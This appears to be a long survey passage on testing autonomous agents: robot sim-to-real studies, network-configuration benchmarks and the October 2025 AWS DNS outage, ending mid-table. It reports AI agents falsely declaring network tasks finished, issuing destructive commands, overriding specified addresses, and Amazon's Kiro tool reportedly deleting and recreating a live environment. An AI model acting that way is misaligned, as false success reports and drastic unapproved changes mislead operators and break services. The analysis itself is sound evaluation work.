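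Simulators differ greatly in how well they predict real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three of them with real robots, using five policies and nine tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Light training in REALM raised its correlation to 0.875. REALM was also the only simulator that matched real robots on which changes caused the most trouble. Unfamiliar objects were the hardest in both, followed by new layouts.

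X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that the company adjusted to match its own robots to within millimetres. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84. The simulator's 44 tasks are much harder than LIBERO's. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under training conditions and 34.3% under other conditions.

### A learned simulator that reproduced the RoboArena ranking

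The closest match to real results comes from *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that does not calculate physics. Its network, trained on videos of real robots, predicts what the cameras will see after each movement. Each test starts with the first images from a real RoboArena attempt. The policy chooses a movement, the network generates the next images, and the policy responds to them, so the test is closed-loop. After 30 simulated seconds, a vision-language model scores the robot's progress from 0 to 5.

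Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies through 4,186 such tests. The policies' average scores correlated with RoboArena's real results (r = 0.989, rank correlation 0.970). By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.94 to 0.998, so the agreement is very strong even at the lower end. The tests took a total of 100 hours on one high-end processor.

This is the strongest evidence so far that simulated results can carry over to real robots. RoboArena's evaluators chose hundreds of tasks in dozens of real places, so the simulator could not match their results by reproducing only a few laboratory scenes. The simulator also reproduced particular mistakes, such as a policy picking up the wrong object both in simulation and in reality. This study compared a simulator with physical robots, whereas the driving study that found a rank correlation of 0.90 compared two benchmarks.

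Learned simulators appear to have improved. In 2025 Jain and colleagues tested an older simulator, Ctrl-World. It often generated impossible images when the robot touched an object, and it ranked some policies wrongly, with an MMRV of 22 points. Jeon and colleagues still consider long tasks with continuous contact a weakness. Their scoring partly compensates by crediting progress made before an error in the generated video. When they counted only complete successes, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

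A developer comparing several policies to find the best can therefore do much of the testing in a simulator of this quality. These tests do not establish whether the best policy is good enough for a factory, because an average progress score over varied tasks does not show how often a policy will drop a particular part on a particular line.

### Failures per day on a production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. Handling real parts on a real line is much closer to operational use than any of the simulated tests.

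To see what 96% would mean in daily use, assume that the robot handles one part every 30 seconds during two eight-hour shifts. That makes 1,920 attempts a day, and

1,920 × 0.04 ≈ 77 failures a day

or one about every 12 minutes. If each box holds ten parts and the failures are independent, only 0.96^10, or 66%, of the boxes would be filled without a failure.

The number of times a person has to help also depends on how many failures the robot can correct by itself, for example by picking up a part it has dropped. If N is the number of attempts, s the success rate and c the share of failures that the robot corrects,

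calls for help = N × (1 − s) × (1 − c)

| Success rate | Failures the robot corrects | Calls for help a day |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | 77 |
| 96% | Half | 38 |
| 96% | 90% | 8 |
| 99% | None | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 2 |
| 99.9% | None | 2 |

Learning to recover can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the success rate. But if the 96% already includes parts that the robot picked up on a second try, a person would have to deal with all the remaining failures.

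Calls for help also reduce uptime, the share of planned time the robot is working. If each call stops the robot for three minutes and the robot corrects none of its failures itself, an average attempt takes 30 + 0.04 × 180 = 37.2 seconds. Uptime is then 30/37.2, or 81%. If the robot corrected 90% of its failures itself, uptime would rise to about 98%, not counting the time the corrections take.

If the robot couldn't correct any failures itself, it would have to succeed in at least 99.95% of attempts to need help less than once a day. Showing this would take about three days in a row without a failure, as with the warehouse arm.

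### Speed and interventions in working deployments

A factory also sets a cycle time, the time allowed for one repetition of a task. A robot that always succeeds but takes twice as long as the other stations on the line will delay the stations after it. LIBERO gives full credit for any success within its step limit. In Tang and colleagues' real-robot trials, the model could take up to 25 rounds of reasoning and movement to pick up one object. If each round took ten seconds, 25 rounds would take more than four minutes.

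Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of regular work at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's targets were a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement of more than 99% of parts in each shift, and no human interventions.

These are targets, not measured results, but they are closer to what a factory needs than benchmark scores are. At the reported average of 72 parts an hour, a robot that placed exactly 99% correctly would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift. To meet the target of no interventions, it would have to correct all seven itself. Counts of interventions and stoppages over several months would be more useful to a buyer than either target.

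### People near the robot

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It covers the whole installation as well as the arm, because even a slow, light arm is dangerous if it holds sharp metal. Where people and robots share a space, the installer can keep them apart, stop the robot when someone approaches, or limit the force of any contact.

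Force limits depend on the part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that ISO has since incorporated into the standard, sets hard limits of 140 newtons for steady pressure on a hand and 65 on the face.

A robot arm needs enough distance to stop before a person reaches it. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If sensors take 0.1 seconds to detect someone and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres before it stops. The required distance is longer than that, to allow for the robot's own movement and for sensor errors.

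A VLA model cannot guarantee any of this by itself, since its next movement depends on a neural network whose output may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene. Installers can put a separate safety controller between the model and the motors to limit speed and force regardless of the model's output. These safety functions are commonly held to a reliability level that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through operation alone would take three million hours, or more than 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead analyse the controller's design and the known failure rates of its components, which is possible for a simple controller but not for a large neural network.

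Cutting the power stops a fixed arm, but a humanoid robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone. In 2025 ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Until such robots have a fallback that is safe around people, a factory can keep them behind a fence, but workers must then stop a robot each time before going in to help it.

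## Networks: agents tested on configuring and repairing networks

Agents that manage communication networks send commands to routers and switches, and one wrong command can disconnect thousands of computers. In October 2021, a faulty change to the routers between Meta's data centres caused a global outage of its services, according to *NetArena*. Before approving a change, a network operator therefore wants to know that traffic will reach all its intended destinations and no others, that nothing will break during the change, and that engineers can undo the change.

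Researchers mostly test network agents in emulators, which run real network software on virtual devices, so a command gets much the same reply as it would from a physical router. These tests are fairly good at measuring where traffic ends up, but they only partly measure interruptions along the way and hardly test whether an agent can undo a change.

### How accepted commands can send traffic the wrong way

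A router looks up each packet's destination in a routing table. RIP is a simple protocol for filling in these tables. Each router sends its neighbours its distance in hops to each destination, and the neighbours use the route with the fewest hops. A distance of 16 means the destination is unreachable.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with four routers, Core, Aria, Eason and Brick, connected in a ring in that order. Three networks, here called A, B and C, are attached to Core. All traffic to A must enter Core over the link from Brick, even traffic from Aria, which has its own link to Core. Brick must reach B through Eason and Aria instead of using its direct link to Core. Aria and Brick must be able to reach C, but Eason must not.

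To steer the traffic for A, the agent told Core to add 5 hops to the distance to A that it announces to Aria. Aria's direct route to A would then count as 6 hops and the route around the ring as 3. To hide C, the agent told Core to add 16 hops to its announcements of C on the same link. Core accepted both commands, but the routing tables were wrong.

| Route | Required | After the accepted commands |
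|---|---|---|
| Aria to A | Round the ring, through Brick | Direct link to Core |
| Aria to C | Reachable | No route |
| Eason to C | No route | Reachable through Brick |

Core keeps only one such rule for each link and direction, so the rule for C had silently replaced the rule for A. The rule for C was also on the wrong router, because Eason could still learn about C from Brick. The agent found both mistakes by reading the routing tables. It restored the rule for A, blocked C on both of Eason's links and passed every test after 19 turns. A test that checked only Core's replies to the two commands would have passed the broken version.

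A change can also interrupt traffic even if the final settings are correct. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives an example with OSPF, a protocol in which neighbouring routers regularly exchange hello messages. One command stops these messages on all of a router's links, and another turns them back on for the link that needs them. This is harmless on a new router, but if a script repeats the commands on a working router, the messages briefly stop on that link and the neighbour may drop the connection. The settings are the same before and after, so comparing them would not reveal the interruption.

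### Three benchmarks compared

| | NetArena | NetAgentBench | NetConfArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Data-centre planning, routing repairs, access rules between online services | Five routing tasks, from basic to expert | 480 versions of 96 configuration tasks |
| How the agent acts | Python code or system commands | Commands to open-source router software | Command lines of one vendor's routers |
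| What counts | Correctness, safety, latency | Required properties, repeatability, valid commands | Hidden tests of the network's final behaviour |
| Best agent's success rate | Below 60% | 24% | 85.2% |

The success rates are not comparable, because the tasks differ and the models come from different generations. NetArena's scoring method is still useful, but its results are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026, because it used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024.

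### Correct results and safe steps

NetArena generates new tasks at random, either by choosing a change for the agent to make or by breaking a working network for it to repair. If s(1), s(2), …, s(T) are the states of the network after each of the agent's T steps,

correct: s(T) matches the intended state

safe: every state from s(1) to s(T) respects the constraints

An agent can repair one link and still fail on safety because it disconnected a working one. In one example, an agent assigned wrong addresses and broke existing connections. In another, an agent deleted part of a running service.

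In a comparison with other benchmarks, *NetArena* reports overall rates of 44% for correctness and 35% for safety. It also reports an average correctness of 24%, probably for a different mix of tasks. An operator needs to know how often runs are both correct and safe, which cannot be calculated from the two overall rates. If 35% of runs were safe, at most 35% were both, and the true share may be much lower.

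In routing tasks, an agent's safety score drops when it issues a configuration command that doesn't fix the problem, even if the command does no damage. An agent can also avoid causing damage by doing nothing. The GPT-4o agents tended to try risky repairs to the access rules, while other agents often failed to act when a safe repair existed.

NetArena also shows that a fair comparison needs many tasks. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 tasks and 2 points with 2,000. A GPT-4o agent and a Qwen agent looked about equally safe on 150 access-rule tasks, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

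High scores can also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. A small Qwen model trained on medium-difficulty planning tasks solved all the medium tasks but failed the hard ones. A version trained on every difficulty was correct at least 96% of the time on each level.

### Long tasks and meltdowns

NetAgentBench models the network as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A command takes the network from a stable state to a pending one while the routers exchange messages. The network then settles into a new stable state or an error state. The same commands always produce the same score, so any difference in scores between runs comes from the agent. Each run is limited to 100 turns or 30 minutes.

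Twabi and colleagues tested four models 75 times each. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of runs, Qwen3-Coder-30b in 12%, Llama-3.3 in 6.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 5.3%. GPT-5's success rate was 60% on the basic task, 13.3% on the intermediate tasks and 16.7% on the expert ones. They report 25 repetitions of each task, but their totals fit 15, which would make these results 9 of 15, 4 of 30 and 5 of 30. They argue that the intermediate tasks, which use OSPF, are especially hard because an early mistake spoils the later steps, but a difference of one run in 30 is too small to show that these tasks are harder than the expert ones.

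The benchmark also records what it calls meltdowns. Signs include repeating a command four times in a row, issuing three destructive commands within five steps, and declaring a task finished when most of it is undone. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%, and Llama-3.3 the lowest, 21.3%. But Llama-3.3 stopped early, after an average of 3.6 turns, which left few turns for a meltdown to occur. Some agents also destroyed settings they had already got right. A test that compares one final answer with a reference solution would count all of these as wrong answers, although an agent that stops early is much less dangerous on a live network than one that keeps deleting things.

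### Hidden tests of network behaviour

Liu and colleagues built NetConfArena by turning manuals, tutorials and lab exercises into 96 task templates and making five versions of each with different names, addresses and other details. They ran four models on all 480 versions, with and without an extra reasoning stage called thinking, for 3,840 runs. Each agent had 20 turns to inspect the network, change it and check the result.

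| Model | Thinking | Tests passed, on average | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% |

The last column matters more to an operator, because a network that passes nine tests out of ten may still send traffic to the wrong place. If an operator made 50 such changes a day at a success rate of 85.2%, about seven would go wrong.

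The number of those mistakes that reach users depends partly on whether the agent notices them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking turned off declared about 367 tasks finished, but the network was wrong in 16 of them (4.4%). Such false reports of success can leave faults in the network. In another 12% of all runs, the network passed every test but the agent ran out of turns before declaring the task finished, which takes up some of an engineer's time.

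Liu and colleagues also compared the agents' settings with a reference solution, as older benchmarks do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully passed more tasks with thinking on, but its settings matched the reference slightly less well, so scoring only the text would have ranked it higher with thinking off.

In the recorded runs, agents failed in several ways. Some couldn't produce the right command for a protocol, and others kept checking the network until their turns ran out. The test allows only one action per turn, but with thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes sent several at once, received an error message, and declared the task finished without having configured anything. It ended 7.9% of runs without trying to change the network, which largely explains why thinking lowered its score.

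A network could pass the hidden tests while also sending traffic somewhere it shouldn't, because the tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the instruction explicitly forbids it. The best agent's 85.2% pass rate is therefore an upper estimate of how often it met the operator's full requirement.

### Finding faults in equipment from several vendors

An agent that configures a small network well may still be poor at finding faults. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 234 tasks based on real maintenance cases from telecom networks, with equipment from vendors including Huawei, Cisco and H3C. The agent must find the cause of a fault in 126 tasks and trace the path that traffic takes in the other 108. It sends diagnostic commands and receives recorded replies, so it cannot repair or damage anything.

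| Who did the task | Causes found | Paths traced |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model on NetConfArena, came last at finding the causes of network faults. Both the software around the model and the task were different. In NetConfArena, the agent is told what to build, while a fault report describes only a symptom, which may appear several devices away from its cause.

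No agent solved more than about a tenth of the tasks in which someone had switched off an interface, the connection point between a device and a cable. These tasks contain about two switched-off interfaces on average, and an answer counts only if it is complete. Scores were also lower when the equipment was more varied. Codex found the cause in 66.7% of tasks with few vendors and device types and in 39.1% of tasks with many. The two groups contained different tasks, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

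Yan and colleagues used 19 tasks to test how agents perform when they have to rely on indirect evidence. Codex solved 14 when it could run the command that revealed the fault, but only 7 when it had to work out the cause from other readings. Claude Code solved 14 in both cases.

In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, Codex did not collect all the evidence that experts considered necessary. The measure is strict because only the commands on one reference route count, and a good engineer might take a shortcut. Still, an engineer approving a repair needs enough evidence to tell whether the diagnosis is sound or just a lucky guess.

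### From an instruction to a setting

People usually describe a network change in ordinary language, and an agent has to translate the description into exact addresses and rules. Suppose a manager writes, "Keep guests away from the payment servers." The agent finds the address range of the guest wifi and blocks it at the main router. If a second building uses a different range, guests there can still reach the servers. If the shop's card readers use the guest wifi, they stop working. The router accepts the rule in both cases because it has no information about who the "guests" are.

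Al-Refai and colleagues describe LUMI, a system that translates such a request into a structured language and then into device settings. The structured version gives a person something precise to check, such as a list of the address ranges to block. It doesn't guarantee that the request was complete or that whoever made it had the authority to, so Al-Refai and colleagues want a separate policy check between the request and the settings. They also cite research showing that attackers can exploit the translation step.

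Agents can also depart from clear instructions. In one NetConfArena task, an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own numbering scheme, which was consistent but didn't meet the specification. Ordinary software could prevent this mistake by rejecting any command that overwrites one of the specified addresses.

*FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests agents on unreliable fault reports from users, including some about networks that have no fault. An agent that assumes every report is accurate might break a working network by trying to repair it.

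### What the emulators leave out

The emulated networks are small. NetAgentBench describes networks of four and five routers, and NetArena's routing tests use one router with two to four groups of computers. NetArena's planning tasks cover a data centre with 5,493 components, but the agent uses Python to edit a data structure representing the data centre, not a running network.

These tests also lack the traffic of a live network. Liu and colleagues check where packets go, but not how long they take or whether a link becomes congested. An agent could therefore pass by moving all the traffic onto a valid backup route that is too slow to carry it. NetConfArena and NetAgentBench each use only one kind of router software, although CTBench's results suggest that mixed equipment is harder.

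Real networks contain dependencies that nobody wrote down, such as an old billing server that still uses an address marked as free. *NetArena* notes that an emulator cannot fully reproduce hidden dependencies, missing measurements or gradual changes in how people run the network. It treats success in an emulator as evidence of reasoning ability under simplified conditions, not as proof that an agent is ready for use.

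In all three configuration benchmarks, the agent is also the only one making changes. On a live network, an engineer or another program may change a router between the agent's check and its next command. Automatic systems without language models can also interfere with each other in this way, as two processes did when updating the same records in the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. The benchmarks could easily test for this by changing a setting halfway through a run and checking whether the agent notices before overwriting it.

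### Agents that depend on the network

An agent may rely on the network it is changing to reach the routers it configures. If it runs in a distant data centre and its command cuts the path to a router, it can no longer see the damage or send a correction. Some routers guard against this by automatically undoing a change unless someone confirms it within a few minutes. Liu and colleagues leave such rollback procedures out of NetConfArena, so its scores don't measure whether an agent would use one.

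*α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested 17 language models as controllers of drones that depend on a network. The tests were simulated conversations with a human supervisor. At each turn, the model received the drone's state and the condition of its link to 6G, the planned next generation of mobile network. Several models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for completing missions and for obeying safety rules, but scores for network robustness fell by up to 30% to 40% on poor links.

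That drop doesn't mean that the drones failed 30% to 40% more missions. Network robustness is a separate score, calculated as

robustness = 0.6 × link quality + 0.2 × adaptation + 0.2 × choice of network service + a small bonus

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The link-quality term falls as the drone spends more turns on a bad link. If it is one minus the share of bad turns, a drone with a bad link for half its mission loses 0.3 points however well it behaves. The robustness score also makes up only 10% of the benchmark's total, so even a 40% drop lowers the total by at most 0.04.

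The benchmark ends a conversation when the link becomes too poor to continue. An operator would want the test to go on, because a drone that loses its controller still has to land, wait or fly home. In the Cruise crash, too, the fallback began at a point where an ordinary test might have stopped.

### How much authority to give an agent

None of the agents in these benchmarks worked on a live network, so their scores don't measure how often they would cause outages on one. Liu and colleagues write that few operators would let a language model configure a production network directly. Al-Refai and colleagues found that in all four fields they surveyed, the most credible systems had limited autonomy. They recommend deciding before deployment when an agent may advise and when it may act.

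The results support starting agents on read-only tasks. Codex traced paths almost as well as the experts, who needed 40 to 60 minutes per task. An engineer can check a proposed path against the routing tables. Finding causes is less reliable, so an engineer should treat the agent's diagnosis as a suggestion. To change the network, an agent could write the commands and test them in an emulated copy. An engineer would then approve them, and the router would undo them automatically if the connection failed.

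## Networks: the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The domain name system (DNS) translates an online service's name into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect to it. If a name has no address on record, nobody can open a new connection to the service, even if its computers are working normally. On the night of 19 October 2025, an automatic system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers of its Northern Virginia region, a large group of data centres, had problems for more than 14 hours.

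The system was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not a language model or a learned controller. But unlike any agent in the network benchmarks, it changed a live network without a person approving each step. Its failure therefore shows what autonomous network control must handle in operation.

AWS automates this work because a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. These records point to load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. They have to change whenever AWS adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic needs to move, which happens too often for people to update them by hand.

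### How an old plan replaced a newer one

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that sets each one's share of the traffic. Three DNS Enactors independently put the plans into effect from separate parts of the region, so that updates continue if one fails.

Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints, the names that customers' programs connect to. According to a conference talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, each endpoint has a lock that only one Enactor can hold at a time, and an Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. After finishing the list, the Enactor deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied,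 because old records would otherwise pile up.

On 19 October one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The table shows what happened next, using illustrative plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the last plan applied | Applies plan 110 too |
| 2 | Finds the lock taken, waits and tries again, several times | Applies newer plans as the Planner writes them |
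| 3 | Still waiting | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110, replacing plan 145 | Starts its clean-up |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is much older than plan 145 |

Each Enactor followed its own rules. The slow one had checked plan 110 when the plan was new, and nothing required it to check again before writing. The fast one deleted a plan that was 35 versions old, as its clean-up rule required. The lock also worked, but it only prevents two Enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time and does not control the order of their changes. Programmers call this fault a race condition because the result depends on the timing of separate processes.

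Deleting plan 110 removed every address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region. Programs that looked up the name received a normal reply, with no error message and no addresses.

### Why the automation could not repair the record

The Enactors were still running, so the next plan should soon have fixed the record. But each update also saves a pointer to the previous plan, so that staff can return to it if the new one causes trouble. The DNS service makes both changes or neither. Since the previous plan no longer existed, the pointer had nothing to refer to, and every update failed.

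The record became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers identified DNS as the source of the outage at 12:38 am. Howard said that hundreds of alarms went off, and one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among them. Many of the team's repair tools also depended on a working Enactor. Engineers restored the record by hand at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 am, once their computers had discarded the empty reply.

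### How recovery overloaded other systems

The DNS failure lasted less than three hours, but the wider disruption continued for almost 12 hours after the repair. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, a management program holds a lease on each physical machine. The lease is a temporary record that the program is in contact with the machine, and EC2 cannot start new virtual servers on a machine that has no lease. The program keeps its leases by checking each machine every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region while it was unreachable.

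When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the computers running the program, which cleared their queues. The program had all its leases back at 5:28 am, three hours after the DNS repair.

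A simple model shows how a system can stay overloaded after the original problem has gone. In Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a server handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and then send the request again, up to three times. For 200 seconds the load rises to 20 requests a second, and the queue grows past 100. A new request then has to wait at least

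100 / 10 = 10 seconds

which is longer than clients are willing to wait. They resend requests that are still in the queue, and the extra copies keep it long. In the simulation the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had returned to normal. Limiting new requests to 8 a second let it drain quickly, much as AWS's limits helped the lease program.

The backlog then spread to the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers. After 5:28 am, this program had hours of delayed changes to process. New servers started but could not communicate properly. The load balancers' health checks, which remove faulty equipment from service, failed on servers whose settings had not arrived yet. Equipment repeatedly left and rejoined the network as its checks failed and passed. This increased the load on the health-check system, which fell behind and triggered an automatic response that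 took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched that response off, and the connection errors stopped.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to components that each recover well alone but disturb one another when connected. Removing a server that fails its health check is sensible when one server is broken, but harmful when hundreds of healthy servers fail the check because they are waiting for their settings. In a model of repeated requests similar to the one above, they found that serving original requests before repeated ones, or making clients wait longer before each new attempt, could prevent the collapse, so adding capacity is not the only remedy.

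### Services affected and changes at AWS

Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but many services need to start new ones or reach DynamoDB. The durations in the table include periods of partial recovery.

| Service | Problem for customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | No new connections | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 virtual servers | Failed launches, or new servers without a working network | 14 h 2 min |
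| Network load balancers | Connection errors | 8 h 39 min |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Errors and delays | 14 h 24 min |
| Amazon Connect, a call-centre service | Busy tones, failed calls and silence on the line | 13 h 24 min |
| Redshift, a service for analysing data | Some databases unavailable | 28 h 18 min |

Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass its account-checking system if that system stopped responding. But the system returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users. A test that only switched off the account-checking system would not have revealed this failure.

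AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors in every region, which froze the DNS records in their last state. This was an acceptable fallback because DynamoDB's staff plan new capacity weeks or months ahead. Engineers corrected the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October. AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, throttling based on queue length, and tests of how the lease program recovers.

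These changes deal with both the original fault and the overload, but one DNS update can still affect a whole region. Howard said the team was dividing DynamoDB into isolated units, each with its own DNS management, and that customers would have to update their software before the work could be finished. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started a debate about running services in several regions. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes took longer to pass between them and the tables in Virginia.

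### Tests that could have found the fault

A functional test gives a component an input and checks the output. It could confirm that the Planner writes a valid plan, that an Enactor refuses a plan older than the current one, and that the clean-up deletes old plans. All these tests would pass despite the fault, because the components behaved this way on 19 October. Testing the components together would reveal the fault only if the test produced the right delay. Howard said that a unit test could run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the outage. By the rule of three, a million clean runs put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for the timings that occur in the test.

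Engineers could instead create the delay on purpose. They would pause one Enactor between its check and its update, let another get dozens of plans ahead, and then let the first continue while the clean-up runs. The test should go on until the next plan has taken effect, because the failed repair turned a brief interruption into a long outage. This method tests the real code, but the engineers have to choose where to put the pauses.

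A model checker removes much of that guesswork by searching every possible order of events in a simplified version of the system. If an Enactor's work has three steps (receive a plan, apply it and clean up), two Enactors can carry out their steps in 20 orders, and three Enactors in 1,680. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) models one Planner and two Enactors, with the rule that the system must never delete the active plan. The checker found a sequence that broke this rule. The fast Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2, the slow one made plan 3 active, and the fast one then deleted plan 3. In a corrected version, the critical steps run as a single operation that no other process can interrupt.

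Whether the fault appears in a model depends on how finely the model divides the work. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) first modeled everything an Enactor does as one step, and the fault could not occur. It appeared only after he split the work into three steps. He and Younas also knew what to look for, because they built their models from AWS's account of the outage.

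AWS had no formal model of this system before October, although it uses such models for other parts of DynamoDB. According to Howard in Kazuya's transcript, the team built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had drifted from the design in small details that led to the race. Modelling the design at the start would probably have shown it to be correct without revealing the fault. The team therefore used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to compare the new model with the code that was running during the outage. It found the important differences, but also some that were only simplifications in the model, so engineers still had to judge which ones mattered.

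None of these searches would have revealed the second stage, which depended on the number of expired leases rather than the order of a few steps. Finding it would require a test that lets leases expire across a very large group of machines and then restores the database. Alvaro and colleagues write that each such load test can take a day or more to set up and run. Their mathematical models can identify risky settings in milliseconds, and in their experience a model with no more than three servers reproduces many of these failures. Engineers can use the models to decide which full-scale tests are worth running.

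### The disputed AI-agent interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a separate, much smaller interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, the report cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

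The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the newspaper, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, though AWS normally requires it.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this one had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

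The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but did not dispute in its published replies that Kiro made the change. Access settings explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A careful engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems, which protects against bad decisions by both people and agents. One incident cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they did.

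A similar dispute followed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

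## What the cases share and where they differ

Amazon's DNS automation, the Texas solar plants and Waymo's cars have little software in common, but some of their failures have the same causes. The table sorts the eight cases by cause, and most appear in several rows because they had more than one.

| Cause | Cases | Could a general agent benchmark catch it if extended? |
|---|---|---|
| The score measured the wrong thing | Grid agents, driving software, robot arms, network agents | Yes, by scoring broken rules separately, but each sector has to supply the rules |
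| The test lacked conditions met in service | Grid agents, Waymo's freeway service, Cruise crash, robot arms, network agents, AWS outage | Partly. Random changes are easy to add, but someone has to think of a police traffic break |
| The system's actions changed its own situation | Driving software, network agents, AWS outage | Yes, with long closed-loop runs |
| The simulator was wrong | Grid agents, solar plants, driving software | No. This takes measurements from real equipment |
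| Many units failed together | Solar plants, Waymo's freeway service, San Francisco power cut, AWS outage | Partly. A test can run many copies at once, but it must include whatever they share |
| The fallback did harm | Solar plants, Cruise crash, San Francisco power cut, AWS outage | Partly. A test can continue after the system stops, but a safe stop means something different in each sector |
| Software or settings changed after testing | Waymo's school bus violations, AWS outage, possibly the solar plants | Yes, if developers repeat the test after every change and it covers the affected behaviour |

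The last three causes appear only among the failures in service. The test programmes could hardly have revealed them, because their tests mostly covered one agent at a time, ended when the task ended and kept the software fixed. The table does not show how common each cause is, since eight well-documented cases are not a random sample.

Some useful benchmark extensions need very little knowledge of a sector. For example, a tester who doesn't understand DNS could still create the delay that exposes the AWS fault. But no generic test would have revealed the errors in the solar plants' models, because finding them required recordings of real faults.

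### Time, reversibility and service data

The sectors differ in how much time a system has to react, whether anyone can undo its mistakes, who can check its work, and how much data from real operation exists.

| | Grids | Vehicles | Robot arms | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
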